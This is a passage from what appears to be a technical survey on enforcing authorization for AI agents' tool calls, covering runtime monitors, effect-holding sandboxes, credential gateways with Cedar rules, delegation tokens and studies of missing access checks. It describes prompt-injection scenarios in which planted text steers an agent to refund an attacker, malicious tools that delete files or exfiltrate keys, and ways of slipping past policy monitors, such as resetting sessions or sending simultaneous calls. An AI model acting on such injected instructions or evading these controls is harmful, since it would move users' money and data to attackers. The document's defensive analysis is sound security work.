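These results support the case for enforcement below the tool call. Drift stopped none of the attacks hidden in tools, scripts or repositories, because the calls that triggered them looked normal. The results also show that the check has to happen before an action takes effect. One malicious tool was presented as a way to validate a code change, but it also deleted a system file. AgentSentinel recognized the deletion and killed the process, but the file had already been deleted.

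AgentBouncer increased the average time per task from 60 to 108 seconds. An average task involved about 28,000 decisions, and the model made only 7.8 of them. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending every request to the model would have taken 25.5 hours per task.

Most of the 36 successful attacks were ambiguous steps, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Others exploited missing information. Five of 20 attempts to put malicious code in a shell startup file succeeded because the model receives the program's request to write to the file but not the content to be written. Reused decisions caused two failures. In one, the model approved access to an entire system folder after a harmless read, and a malicious tool later read a kernel setting there.

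The larger concern is that an attacker who can write into the user's task can influence the model through that text. The two kinds of attack that wrote into the task succeeded 14.1 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for the other two. Dantuluri and Sundi would reject this design because they require that a model never make the authorization decision. Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantee and recommend combining AgentBouncer with narrow permissions.

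Handing system calls to a separate process also brings back the timing problem of the early monitors. The Linux kernel documentation says such tools should copy a call's arguments out of the program's memory before making any decision. None of the four kinds of attack in the evaluation targeted this weakness.

### Holding an effect until more is known

AgentBouncer has to decide whether to allow an action as soon as a program attempts it. Hempel and colleagues argue that this is often too early, because legitimate work and the first step of an attack can look the same. In their example, a coding agent gets instructions from a setup guide to install a commit hook, a program that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such hooks, so blocking them breaks real work, but allowing them may leave a malicious hook in the repository.

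KAIROS instead holds the hook in a temporary copy of the agent's working directory while the agent continues its work. When the agent saves its code, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. KAIROS blocks that request and, based on this evidence, discards the hook too.

This is why holding can enforce more rules than refusing. Like an edit automaton, KAIROS can wait to see what happens next, so it can enforce a rule such as "keep the hook only if it doesn't try to send out secrets". Nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, because the real directory stays unchanged until KAIROS releases the held files.

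The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and all its file changes and network requests cross the same boundary. For each one, a written policy asks up to three questions:

- Does a rule forbid the effect? If so, KAIROS refuses it.
- Do the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source?
- May the data it carries go to that destination?

If no rule forbids the effect and both other answers are yes, KAIROS releases it. Everything else goes to a second model or a person, along with the user's task and the record of what the agent has done. The second model can release a held effect but cannot override a refusal.

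KAIROS can hold a request that changes something on another server at the boundary while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. It can't defer a web page fetch this way, so it has to decide whether to allow the fetch before sending it. It also can't erase a cancelled action from the agent's context, so it has to tell the agent that the action never took effect.

On AgentDojo, KAIROS cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1 percent of its tasks, about the same as with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse everything it would have held, attacks succeeded about as often as before, but the agent completed only 42.7 percent of its tasks. The policy therefore provides most of the security, and holding effects for a second opinion instead of refusing them lets the agent complete more of its tasks. The benefit shrinks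 on long tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, an agent under attack completed 37.1 percent of them with KAIROS and 55.5 percent with no defence, partly because later steps often needed an effect that KAIROS was still holding. On a third benchmark, an attacker that kept rewriting its instructions to get past KAIROS succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases.

None of these benchmarks tested the virtual machine. They simulate their tools in memory, so there are no real files or connections to intercept, and Hempel and colleagues passed the tool calls to KAIROS through an adapter. The policy could therefore use the names of tools and the roles of their arguments, which it would not have at a real boundary. The results are good evidence for the decision procedure but little evidence of how well it would work on raw file and network traffic. In a separate speed test, the real boundary added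 about 2 milliseconds per file operation and 1 millisecond per web request.

KAIROS comes closer than an ordinary sandbox to stopping action (a), because its proxy decrypts the payment request and its policy can depend on where the account number came from. The script in action (b) sends the same request across the same boundary, so KAIROS would treat it the same way. But KAIROS assigns trust to a source as a whole, and the shop's look-up tool returns the customer's delivery notes together with the payment record. If the shop declared its order database a trusted source, the attacker's account number would count as trusted and the refund would go out. To prevent this, the shop would have to serve customers' text from a separate, untrusted source. KAIROS would then hold the attacker's refund, but it still could not check that an account matches the order, since any account number the agent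 had read from a trusted record would pass.

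## The view that a gateway should hold the credentials

A sandbox can hide the payment key from a script, but the refund tool still needs the key, so it stays somewhere in the agent's application. Supporters of gateways want to move the key out of the application and into a separate service. The agent then has to send each refund request to that service, which adds the key and forwards the request to the payment provider if a rule allows the refund.

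The case for this design relies on the payment provider, which already refuses any request without a valid key, whichever program sent it. If only the gateway has a key, the provider will refuse any request that bypasses the gateway. The shop can therefore mediate all its payments without finding every path through its own code.

Forgetting a step also becomes much less dangerous. If a refund tool holds the key and its developer leaves out the check, the tool works in testing and can later pay an attacker. If a developer forgets to connect a new refund tool to the gateway, the tool has no key and can't pay anyone, which somebody will notice as soon as they try it. A colleague who gives the agent a shell also doesn't open a new way to move money.

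Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a gateway of this kind as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that checks written into agents and tools are more robust than instructions in a prompt, but are hard to audit once they are scattered across many services. A gateway keeps the rules in one place. Security teams can change them without modifying the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

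### A refund call through AgentCore

Suppose the shop registers its refund tool with an AgentCore gateway. Based on AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the attacker's refund in action (a) would take this route:

1. *Receipt.* The agent's application sends the call to the gateway, which acts as an MCP server. With the call it sends an access token from the shop's identity provider, the service that signs users in.
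2. *Identity.* The gateway validates the token and checks that it belongs to an application the shop has approved.
3. *Policy.* A policy engine receives the tool's name, the arguments and the token's claims, which are statements about the user such as a name or role. If any "forbid" rule matches, the engine denies the call. Otherwise it allows the call only if a "permit" rule matches. If no rule matches, it denies the call.
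4. *Credential.* The gateway adds the credential that the refund service requires and forwards the call.
5. *Effect.* The refund service carries out the request and the money moves.

The rules are in Cedar, an open-source authorization language that AWS developed. AWS's *Setting up Outbound Auth* describes three kinds of credential for step 4: an API key, an OAuth token, and the gateway's own role in AWS's permission system. The role is for tools that run on AWS. If the refund tool is a function hosted there, the shop gives the gateway's role permission to call it, and the function can keep the payment key. For keys that the gateway supplies, AgentCore separates storage from use so that agents "never have direct access to long-term secrets", according to AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity*.

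The gateway also uses the rules for capability gating. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny, so it never appears in the model's context.

The policy check in step 3 is optional. The shop has to attach a policy engine to the gateway and set it to enforce its decisions. In the other mode, the engine only logs what it would have decided, which helps with testing rules on live traffic. Without an enforcing engine, the gateway would still keep the key away from the agent, but it would add the key to any refund the agent requested.

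Okta, which sells sign-in and identity services, also launched an agent gateway in September 2026, after first offering it on request as a research release. In an interview reported in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026), Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, said the company had mostly not been "inline" before. Its software decided who could sign in but did not stand between a program and its actions. The launch shows that an established vendor expects demand for gateways, but it doesn't show how many agents run behind one.

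### A rule for the refund

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* uses a refund tool as an example. Its only rule permits refunds under 1,000 dollars, so the gateway allows a test request for 500 dollars and denies one for 2,000. This rule would not stop action (a), because the attacker asks for an ordinary amount. The gateway would add the shop's authority to the attacker's request and become a confused deputy itself.

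The shop needs a rule about the destination. Adapted from AWS's examples, it could look like this:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("paid_from") &&
  context.input.destination == principal.getTag("paid_from") &&
  context.input.amount > 0 &&
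  context.input.amount < 1000
};
```

The first three conditions specify the kind of user, the tool and the gateway ("shop-gateway" stands for its full identifier). Each "tag" is a claim from the access token, and "context.input" contains the arguments that the model supplied. The rule assumes that the identity provider puts the account the customer paid from into the token when the customer signs in. The model can't alter that claim, so the attacker's account doesn't match it, no permit applies and the engine denies the refund. This rule adds a lower limit on the amount because AWS's tutorial rule would also permit a negative refund.

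Another of AWS's examples contains the kind of mistake that fail-safe defaults make easy to notice. The rule is meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but it tests whether the amount is below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

### Rules that depend on earlier calls

The rule must be more precise when a customer has paid for different orders from different accounts. Cedar evaluates each request on its own, so in 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension whose rules can refer to earlier calls. Every Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now presents Dogwood as the language for AgentCore policies.

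One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier look-up returned. The shop could similarly permit a refund only to an account that the order look-up returned, within the past hour, as the paying account for that order. The look-up would also have to go through the gateway and return the paying account as a separate field. The rule would check only that field, so an account number in the delivery notes would not satisfy it. KAIROS, by contrast, trusts or distrusts the look-up's result as a whole.

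This history covers a single session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. That does little harm to the refund rule, because a new session contains no look-up and the engine refuses the refund. But a caller can avoid a rule that forbids an action after an earlier event by starting a new session. For example, the shop could implement "no outside email after reading an untrusted document" by forbidding the email tool after an order look-up. A caller could then look up an order, start a new session with an empty history, and send the email. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the same warning about limits on the number of calls. The shop's application should therefore choose the identifier, and no program under the model's control should be able to call the gateway with a different one.

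Simultaneous calls can also get past a policy that limits a total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a policy that caps total transfers at 5,000 dollars and an agent that requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once. If the policy adds up completed transfers, it allows all three because none has completed yet. Changing one word makes the policy add up requests instead, so it denies the third.

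One drawback of Dogwood's conditions on earlier events is that Cedar's analysis tool doesn't support them, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. The tool translates ordinary rules into mathematical formulas and can prove, for example, that a rule never permits anything or that an edit made the policy more permissive.

### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

Suppose the support agent delegates refunds to a sub-agent and gives it a copy of its own token. The sub-agent can then also send email and look up any order, and so can an attacker who hijacks it.

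With narrowing delegation, each hand-over produces a new token that expires soon and carries fewer rights. Write *A*₀ for the set of actions that a person originally granted and *A*ₖ for the set that remains after *k* hand-overs. Each new set must lie within the previous one:

*A*₀ ⊇ *A*₁ ⊇ *A*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *A*ₙ

However long the chain becomes, the last agent can't do anything that the person didn't grant to the first.

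Dantuluri and Sundi, whose audit found no such confinement in three agent frameworks, built a broker that works this way. It stands between the agents and their tools, as a gateway does. For the refund agent, it would proceed as follows:

1. The support agent presents its token and requests a narrower one for the refund agent.
2. The broker confirms that the token belongs to the support agent, since only its proper holder may delegate.
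3. The broker issues a token that covers only the refund task and works only with the refund agent's identity. It signs the token with a secret key, so any later change to the limits makes the signature invalid.
4. When the refund agent calls a tool, the broker checks the signature, the caller's identity and whether anyone has revoked the token. It then compares the call with the token's limits.

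No model takes part in these decisions. If the shop revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

The prototype, about 160 lines of Python, withstood 11 attacks on its design, such as removing a limit or using an expired token, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In another test, an attacker who had a stolen token and could present the victim's identity could use the token. Dantuluri and Sundi had expected this, because the scheme assumes that identities are secure. This matters for the shop because a script that the agent starts on its own machine may be able to present the agent's identity.

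In the most striking result, a compromised sub-agent could reach a mean of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it, over 2,000 randomly generated scenarios. But the environment is artificial, and the numbers follow almost directly from its design. Without the broker, every agent holds a credential for everything, so 8,100 is just the number of actions that Dantuluri and Sundi created. The 1.5 is the average size of the delegated task. They accept that the ratio is not the main point. The more important result is that the damage depends on the size of the task and doesn't grow with the number of tools.

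Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a token took 5.4. A gateway on another machine would add a network round trip, which takes far longer than either but much less time than a model's response. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to the frameworks they audited, tested it with a live model or released its code.

Narrowing a token limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the narrower token can still allow a harmful action. Suppose the support agent's token allows refunds to any account. After reading the planted note, the agent could request a token for a single refund to the attacker's account. The broker would issue it because it is narrower than the agent's own token. To stop action (a), the shop's own code would have to restrict the support agent's token to refunds to the paying account before the model reads the notes.

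### What the deployer must arrange

The script in action (b) uses the payment key that the agent's process holds. If the gateway holds the key instead, the script's direct request to the provider fails. The script could still call the gateway with the agent's access token, but the gateway would apply the same rule it applies to any other refund call, so the script would gain nothing over action (a).

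All this holds only if the gateway is the only way to use the shop's authority. *Causality Laundering* claims complete mediation only where its proxy is the sole path to the tool server, and calls this routing "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee". AWS describes its gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but also says that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway.

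Withholding the key makes this condition easier to meet. The shop no longer has to prove that nothing else can reach the payment provider, only that nothing else has a credential the provider will accept. It still has to arrange several things:

- *No stray credentials.* The agent's programs must not be able to read a copy of the key in a settings file, an old log or the environment. The agent's own cloud role also needs attention, because a role with permission to call the refund function directly doesn't need the key.
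- *No direct network route.* Some internal services accept any request from inside the company's network, so there is no credential to withhold. As the survey that Dantuluri and Sundi cite found, many remote MCP servers also expose tools without authentication. A firewall or sandbox has to block the agent's direct route to such services.
- *Local tools sent through the gateway too.* AgentCore's gateway stands between the agent and remote tools. A shell or a local MCP server runs beside the agent, where the dispatcher can call it without the gateway. The shop could move the shell to a separate machine behind the gateway, but the gateway would still see only the command.
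- *A gateway that identifies its callers.* For simplicity, AWS's tutorial turns off the identity check in step 2 and sends its test refunds from the command line. If a shop copied that setup, any program that could reach the gateway's address could request a refund. AWS tells developers to turn the check on in production.

AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* sorts organizations into five levels of maturity, with the gateway at level three, default-deny rules at level four, and controls on outgoing network traffic only at level five. That order is reasonable for payments, where withholding the key already protects the shop, but it leaves a serious gap for effects that don't need the shop's credentials. A script could delete files on the agent's machine or send customers' records to an attacker's server. That server would accept the records without a key from the shop, so only a restriction on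 the script's network access could stop the leak.

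## How often developers leave out optional security checks

Setting up a gateway takes work, as do most other ways of relieving developers of the check. Whether that work is worthwhile depends partly on how often developers forget checks they have to add themselves. Nobody seems to have counted missing authorization checks in deployed agents, so the evidence comes mainly from websites, mobile apps and MCP servers.

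Studies of these systems count both omitted checks and misused checks. An omitted check is missing from the code, as when a refund function never checks the destination account. A misused check is in the code but is wrong or switched off, as when the function compares the destination with an account number that the model supplied. A framework that refuses to run unchecked tools would catch omitted checks but not misused ones.

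### What OWASP's percentages measure

Every few years, the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. Broken access control has ranked first since 2021. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) uses data on more than 2.8 million applications, mostly from companies that test software. It reports that on average 3.73 percent of the applications tested had one or more of 40 access-control weaknesses.

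*A00:2021*, the introduction to the previous edition, defines an incidence rate as the percentage of applications with one particular weakness, among those that one organization tested in one year. The average is therefore taken over many separate rates, and it probably isn't the share of applications with any access-control problem.

The published average of 3.73 percent per weakness could mean that few applications have any of the 40 weaknesses or that most do. Suppose each weakness affects exactly 3.73 percent of applications. If the same applications have all 40, then 3.73 percent of applications have at least one. If the weaknesses occur independently, the share with at least one is 1 − 0.9627^40, or about 78 percent.

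OWASP's *A01:2021* (2021) says that 94 percent of applications "were tested for" broken access control. The highest test coverage for any weakness in the category, meaning the percentage of applications tested for that weakness, was 94.55 percent. Splunk's *The OWASP Top 10 Explained* misreports the 94 percent as the share of tested applications in which OWASP found broken access control in 2021.

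OWASP itself seems to have made the mistake in 2025. Its page on broken access control states that 100 percent of the applications tested "were found to have" some form of it, and ThreatCluster's *#1 category on the OWASP Top 10* repeats the sentence. The highest test coverage that year was also 100 percent, so OWASP probably updated the number from 2021 and, in rewording the sentence, changed its meaning from test coverage to the share of applications with the flaw.

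The table compares the two editions. Some 2025 figures come from two blog summaries of OWASP's data: *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2026), which has the same title as OWASP's list, and *The OWASP Top 10* (2025), which covers the release candidate.

| Broken access control | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in the category | 34 | 40 |
| Applications in the whole data set | Over 500,000 | Over 2.8 million |
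| Average incidence | 3.81% | 3.73% |
| Highest incidence | 55.97% | 20.15% |
| Average test coverage | 47.72% | 42.93% |
| Highest test coverage | 94.55% | 100% |
| Total occurrences | 318,487 | 1,839,701 |

The last row rules out both large figures as measures of prevalence. OWASP counts an application once for each weakness it has, however many times the weakness appears in the code. If OWASP counted occurrences in 2025 as it did in 2021, the 1,839,701 occurrences could affect at most that many applications, or 66 percent of 2.8 million. The same calculation for 2021 gives at most 64 percent. Veracode's *What are the OWASP Top 10 Vulnerabilities?* also makes 100 percent hard to believe. Veracode, which contributed data to both editions, scanned over a million applications and found that nearly half had at least one flaw from any of the ten categories.

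Even a correct prevalence figure for this category would not measure how often developers forget checks, because missing authorization was only one of its 34 weaknesses in 2021. The others included open redirects, which send visitors to an attacker's site, and the confused deputy problem. On the other hand, OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically. A scanner can detect that an administrator's page opens without a login, but it has no information about which account should receive a refund, so the data probably underrepresent forgotten checks of the second kind.

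### Missing authorization in MITRE's ranking

MITRE, an American nonprofit, catalogues software weaknesses and ranks them each year using publicly reported vulnerabilities. Unlike OWASP's category, the ranking separates omitted checks from faulty ones. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* ranks missing authorization 4th, up from 9th, and incorrect authorization 17th, up from 18th.

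GCVE's *Missing Authorization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 18,957 reports of the weakness. One from August 2026 concerns Weblate, a platform for translating software. Weblate checked permissions elsewhere before showing a project's private change history, but provided it without those checks through some of its RSS feeds, which publish updates for other programs to read. As with the shop's shell tool, the developers had protected one way of reaching the resource but not another.

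MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the score of a weakness *X* as

Score(*X*) = Fr(*X*) × Sv(*X*) × 100

Fr is the number of reports that name *X* as the root cause, and Sv is the average severity of those reports. MITRE rescales both from 0 for the lowest value in the data to 1 for the highest. The 2025 data contained 39,080 reports. The formula does not include the number of programs that exist or the number of operations in them that need a check, so a weakness can rise because developers make the mistake more often, because researchers look for it more, or because other weaknesses decline.

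MITRE also changed its method in 2025 by using the classifications as supplied. Previously, it converted every report to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, so a report of a narrow weakness often counted towards a broader one. The change could not have added reports to missing authorization, which was already in the simplified set, but it could have improved that weakness's rank by reducing the counts of other weaknesses.

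That probably happened in at least one case. Out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes outside the memory reserved for some data, fell from 2nd to 5th, while two narrower forms of the same error, stack-based and heap-based buffer overflows, were ranked separately at 14th and 16th. The change may also have affected some of the four other weaknesses that missing authorization passed. But missing authorization had already risen from 11th to 9th in 2024, according to Socket, a software security company, and MITRE's *2024 methodology* (2024) confirms that the old conversion still applied that year. The new method therefore explains part of the rise, but probably not all of it.

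MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) also shows a change in who classifies reports. The share classified by the organization that issued them rose from 53 to 67 percent in a year. MITRE notes that issuers with many reports may classify them differently from the analysts who previously did so, and it has not compared issuers. Although the ranking is good evidence that people keep finding many missing authorization checks, it only weakly supports the claim that developers are forgetting them more often.

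The ranking also lists how many vulnerabilities of each kind are known to have been used in attacks. The count is zero for missing authorization and 11 for missing authentication on a critical function, which ranks only 21st. Attackers may prefer flaws that don't require an account. Victims may also rarely notice attacks that exploit missing authorization, because a logged-in user who opens someone else's record looks much like any other user.

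The 2025 CWE Top 25 is still the latest edition. The US cybersecurity agency CISA announced it on 11 December 2025 (*2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, 2025), and MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) listed no successor as of early October 2026.

### Omitted checks in web applications

Researchers can look for omitted checks directly in source code. The main difficulty is that a program doesn't come with a list of the checks it should contain, so they have to infer one.

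*RoleCast* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2011) relies on the fact that web applications usually handle each type of user, such as customers or administrators, in a separate group of files. It finds the operations that change the database and works out which variables the code in each group normally tests before those operations. It then reports any operation that lacks the usual test. For example, if nine administrator pages confirm the user's role before deleting a record and a tenth doesn't, it reports the tenth as suspicious.

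*Finding Security Bugs in Web Applications using a Catalog of Access Control Patterns* (Near and Jackson, 2016) starts from common rules instead, such as "users may edit only their own records". Its tool lists the ways an application exposes its data and reports those that fit none of the rules. *Detecting Broken Object-Level Authorization Vulnerabilities in Database-Backed Applications* (Huang et al., 2024) looks for code that lets a user name a record without confirming that the user is entitled to it. This is close to the shop's problem, where the model names an account and nothing confirms that the customer paid from it.

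| Study | Applications | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 11, written in PHP and JSP | 13 | 3 |
| Near and Jackson | 50 popular Ruby on Rails projects | 23 | 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | 25 popular database-backed applications | 193 | About 22% of reports |

The averages range from about 0.5 to nearly 8 flaws per application. The tools look for different things, and the newest may be better at finding flaws, so the numbers don't show that developers have become more careless. The averages also don't give the chance of forgetting any one check, which would require a count of all the operations that needed one.

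The results show that omissions survive in established applications whose developers clearly knew that checks were necessary, since they had written many of them. The real totals are probably higher, because every tool misses some flaws. RoleCast, in particular, relies on most of the code being right, so it would miss the flaws in an application with no authorization checks at all, because the code would be consistent. For the same reason, it would not flag an agent whose developer never added a check to any tool.

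### Misused checks in mobile apps

The best-known mobile studies mostly concern misuse. When an app opens an encrypted connection, it should check the server's certificate, a signed document that ties an encryption key to the server's name. Android makes this check by default. *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android* (Fahl, Harbach and colleagues, 2012) searched 13,500 popular free apps and found code that weakens the check in 1,074 of them, or 8 percent. Of these, 790 accepted any certificate, and 284 accepted a certificate regardless of the server name on it.

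A search like this can overstate the danger because some apps contain code that they never run. Fahl and colleagues therefore tried to intercept the traffic of 100 selected apps and succeeded with 41. The developers of these apps had replaced a check that would otherwise have run, rather than forgetting an optional call.

Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012) found the same kind of failure in payment software. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* collects cases but doesn't estimate a rate. In one case, the developer of an Amazon payment library tried to turn on the comparison of server names by setting an option to "true". The underlying networking library required the number 2 and treated "true" as 1, which left the comparison off. Georgiev and colleagues mostly blame confusing library interfaces. The case also shows that an optional check can fail to protect even a developer who remembers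 to use it.

*An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (Egele, Brumley and colleagues, 2013) reports the highest rate. Of 11,748 apps that used encryption functions, 10,327, or 88 percent, broke at least one of six basic rules. One rule forbids a mode of encryption that leaves repeated patterns in the data visible. Android's library used that mode by default, so a developer could break the rule by not specifying a mode. The result suggests that much depends on a library's defaults, though the 88 percent is not a rate of forgotten authorization checks.

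Two later studies are closer to authorization. *Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) compared different routes to the same sensitive operation inside Android and reported where one route required a permission and another did not. It found at least 14 such differences that an app could exploit to get around Android's security rules. Operating system developers had left out these checks, so expertise doesn't prevent the mistake.

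Zuo, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Why Does Your Data Leak?*, examined about 1.6 million apps that might store data with cloud providers and identified 15,098 back-end servers open to data leaks. Some developers had put a powerful key inside the app, where anyone could extract it. Others had set the access rules so loosely that strangers could read the data. The total includes both mistakes, so it does not measure missing authorization alone. Dividing it by 1.6 million would also give a misleading rate, since many of the apps did not use the cloud services in question.

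### MCP servers without authentication

The evidence closest to agents comes from MCP servers, whose operators can decide whether to require any credentials. The survey that Dantuluri and Sundi cite is by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They searched two databases of internet-connected machines for signs of MCP, which gave 28,715 candidate addresses.
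2. They sent each address the message that opens an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. When two researchers checked 100 of these by hand, they found one false positive.
3. They recorded what each server required before it would offer its tools.

| Requirement | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

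Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. Their operators may have left out authentication on purpose, so the 40.55 percent figure does not measure how often developers forget a check they need. One server was clearly open by mistake. It belonged to a company's customer database and was meant for internal use, but anyone who could connect could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home addresses.

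The percentage may also be off if open servers are duplicated in the data more or less often than the others. At this stage, Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates only by network address and port. When they later examined 1,118 OAuth servers more closely, they discarded 387 as redundant, for example because several addresses led to the same service. Another 32 of the 1,118 advertised OAuth but required no authentication.

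After further exclusions, 119 of these servers were suitable for full testing. Every one had at least one authentication flaw, for a total of 325. These are misused checks, since the servers did ask for credentials. The sample is unusual because it contains only servers that let new client programs register automatically, and flaws in that feature affected 96.6 percent of them.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a smaller survey from July 2026, which found about 640 active servers and fully audited 414. The audit produced 380 findings of deficient authentication. This category covers several deficiencies, and one server might account for more than one finding, so the result doesn't mean that 92 percent of the audited servers had no login. Such figures can also go out of date quickly, as 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round of measurement were missing from the fourth, three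 days later.

Both surveys measure authentication, which establishes who is calling, but not authorization, which determines what that caller may do. A server counted as protected in the table may still accept any destination account, so the share of servers without adequate per-call authorization could be well above 40 percent. But a server that offers only public information may need neither check.

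### Applications written by AI

AI now writes much of the code that would contain these checks. OWASP added a warning about trusting AI-generated code to its 2025 material, basing it on community feedback and professional experience. Tanya Janca, one of the OWASP Top 10's lead authors, said that OWASP "didn't have data" showing that such code causes significantly more risk than human code, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*.

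In 2025, Matt Palmer, an engineer at Replit, scanned 1,645 web applications for missing authorization. They were made with Lovable, a competing service that builds applications from a description in ordinary language. Many Lovable applications send requests from the user's browser straight to a database, so the database's own rules about who may read each row are the only authorization check. Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reports that in 170 of the applications, or about 10 percent, these rules were missing or too weak to protect at least one part of the database.

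This is a rate for whole applications, and it combines omitted rules with faulty ones. Palmer's employer competes with Lovable, and the scan had no comparison group of similar applications written by people. Coding models have also improved a lot since early 2025. The scan is most useful for showing how the omission happens. A person who asks for a guest list or a shop probably won't ask for row-level access rules, and the application works without them. Lovable disputed the vulnerability report, arguing that customers are responsible for protecting their applications' data. Agent framework makers take much the same position.

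AI could also reduce omissions. A model can do the tedious work of reviewing every tool for a missing check, and it can write the tests that developers tend to postpone. But someone has to ask for this unless the coding tool does it by default.

### From one tool to fifty

A low rate of forgetting can still leave most large applications with a gap. Suppose that developers fail to add a necessary check to each tool with probability *p*, and that each tool is independent of the others. The probability that all *n* tools are covered is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.02, this gives:

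| Tools that need a check | Probability that all have one |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.02 |

If developers forget 2 percent of checks, an application with 50 tools will be missing one check on average and has about a 64 percent chance of missing at least one. To be 95 percent sure that all 50 tools are covered, developers would have to forget only about one check in a thousand. The 2 percent rate is an illustrative assumption, as none of the studies measures it.

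Omissions are also probably not independent of each other. One developer often writes many tools, copies them from the same template and has them reviewed by the same colleague, so whether the tools include the check depends on whether the template does. In the extreme case, 2 percent of teams forget all their checks and the rest forget none. The average omission rate is still 2 percent, but 98 percent of applications are fully covered.

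Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose nine teams in ten forget 0.5 percent of their checks and the tenth forgets 15.5 percent, which again averages 2 percent. The probability that an application with 50 tools is fully covered is then

0.9 × 0.995^50 + 0.1 × 0.845^50 ≈ 0.70

So correlation can make complete coverage much more common than the simple formula suggests. The average number of unprotected tools is still one per application in all three versions, but correlation concentrates them in fewer applications, where an attacker would find many gaps at once.

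Developers also probably omit checks more often for some tools than for others. They may take special care with the refund tool because it obviously moves money. A tool that changes a customer's stored bank details might get less attention, although an attacker could use it to redirect the next refund. Tools added in a hurry after the security review are probably at greater risk too.

The same arithmetic applies to a hook in the dispatcher, which a developer has to remember only once per application. If developers forget the hook in 2 percent of applications, and each omission exposes all 50 tools, the average is still one unprotected tool per application. The hook's advantage must therefore come from developers forgetting it less often. That is plausible, because a single test with a forbidden call is enough to reveal a missing hook.

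### Frameworks that check by default

Web developers have dealt with forgotten checks partly by making pages require a login by default. Adding Spring Security to an application built with Spring Boot, a popular Java framework, puts every page behind a login until the developer changes the configuration. Django, a Python framework, added an optional feature in 2024 that requires a login for all pages except those developers mark as public. Both are fail-safe defaults, since forgetting to configure a page leaves it too restricted rather than too open.

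With Pundit, an authorization library for Ruby on Rails, developers write an authorization call in each action and can have the library raise an error if an action finishes without one. This catches omitted authorization, whereas a login requirement catches only omitted authentication. Because the error comes after the action has run, the application can still withhold a page but may be too late to stop a refund. Pundit's documentation describes the feature as a development aid, not a failsafe. An agent framework that copied it would need to look for the check before running the tool, or rely on tests with simulated payments.

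OWASP offers some evidence that standard frameworks help. Authentication failures fell from second place to seventh in its 2021 list, and OWASP said the wider availability of standardized frameworks "seems to be helping". They stayed seventh in 2025, when OWASP again said such frameworks appeared to help. Over the same period, broken access control rose from fifth place to first and stayed there. We would expect this if frameworks can supply a login system for any application but not the application's own rules, such as who may receive a refund.

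The evidence is only suggestive, because OWASP changed what its categories cover between editions and a category's rank also depends on the others. A change in rank can therefore mislead. For example, Injection fell from third to fifth in 2025. *The OWASP Top 10* attributes the drop to frameworks that handle database queries safely by default, but OWASP says that two other categories moved past it.

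The studies of apps and servers are consistent with OWASP's remark. Android checked certificates by default, and 8 percent of apps contained code to weaken the check. MCP makes authorization optional, and about 40 percent of servers had no authentication. Android's library defaulted to a weak encryption mode, and 88 percent of apps broke at least one encryption rule. These studies cover different mistakes, populations and years, so the differences between their percentages don't measure the effect of a default, but together they suggest that defaults matter.

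CISA wants software makers to eliminate whole classes of weakness. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5 percent of the entries in the agency's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities belong to types that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes their persistence to organizational culture and slow adoption of secure design rather than a lack of technical solutions. Eliminating omitted authorization checks would mean refusing to run any operation that has no authorization rule.

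### How far the evidence applies to agents

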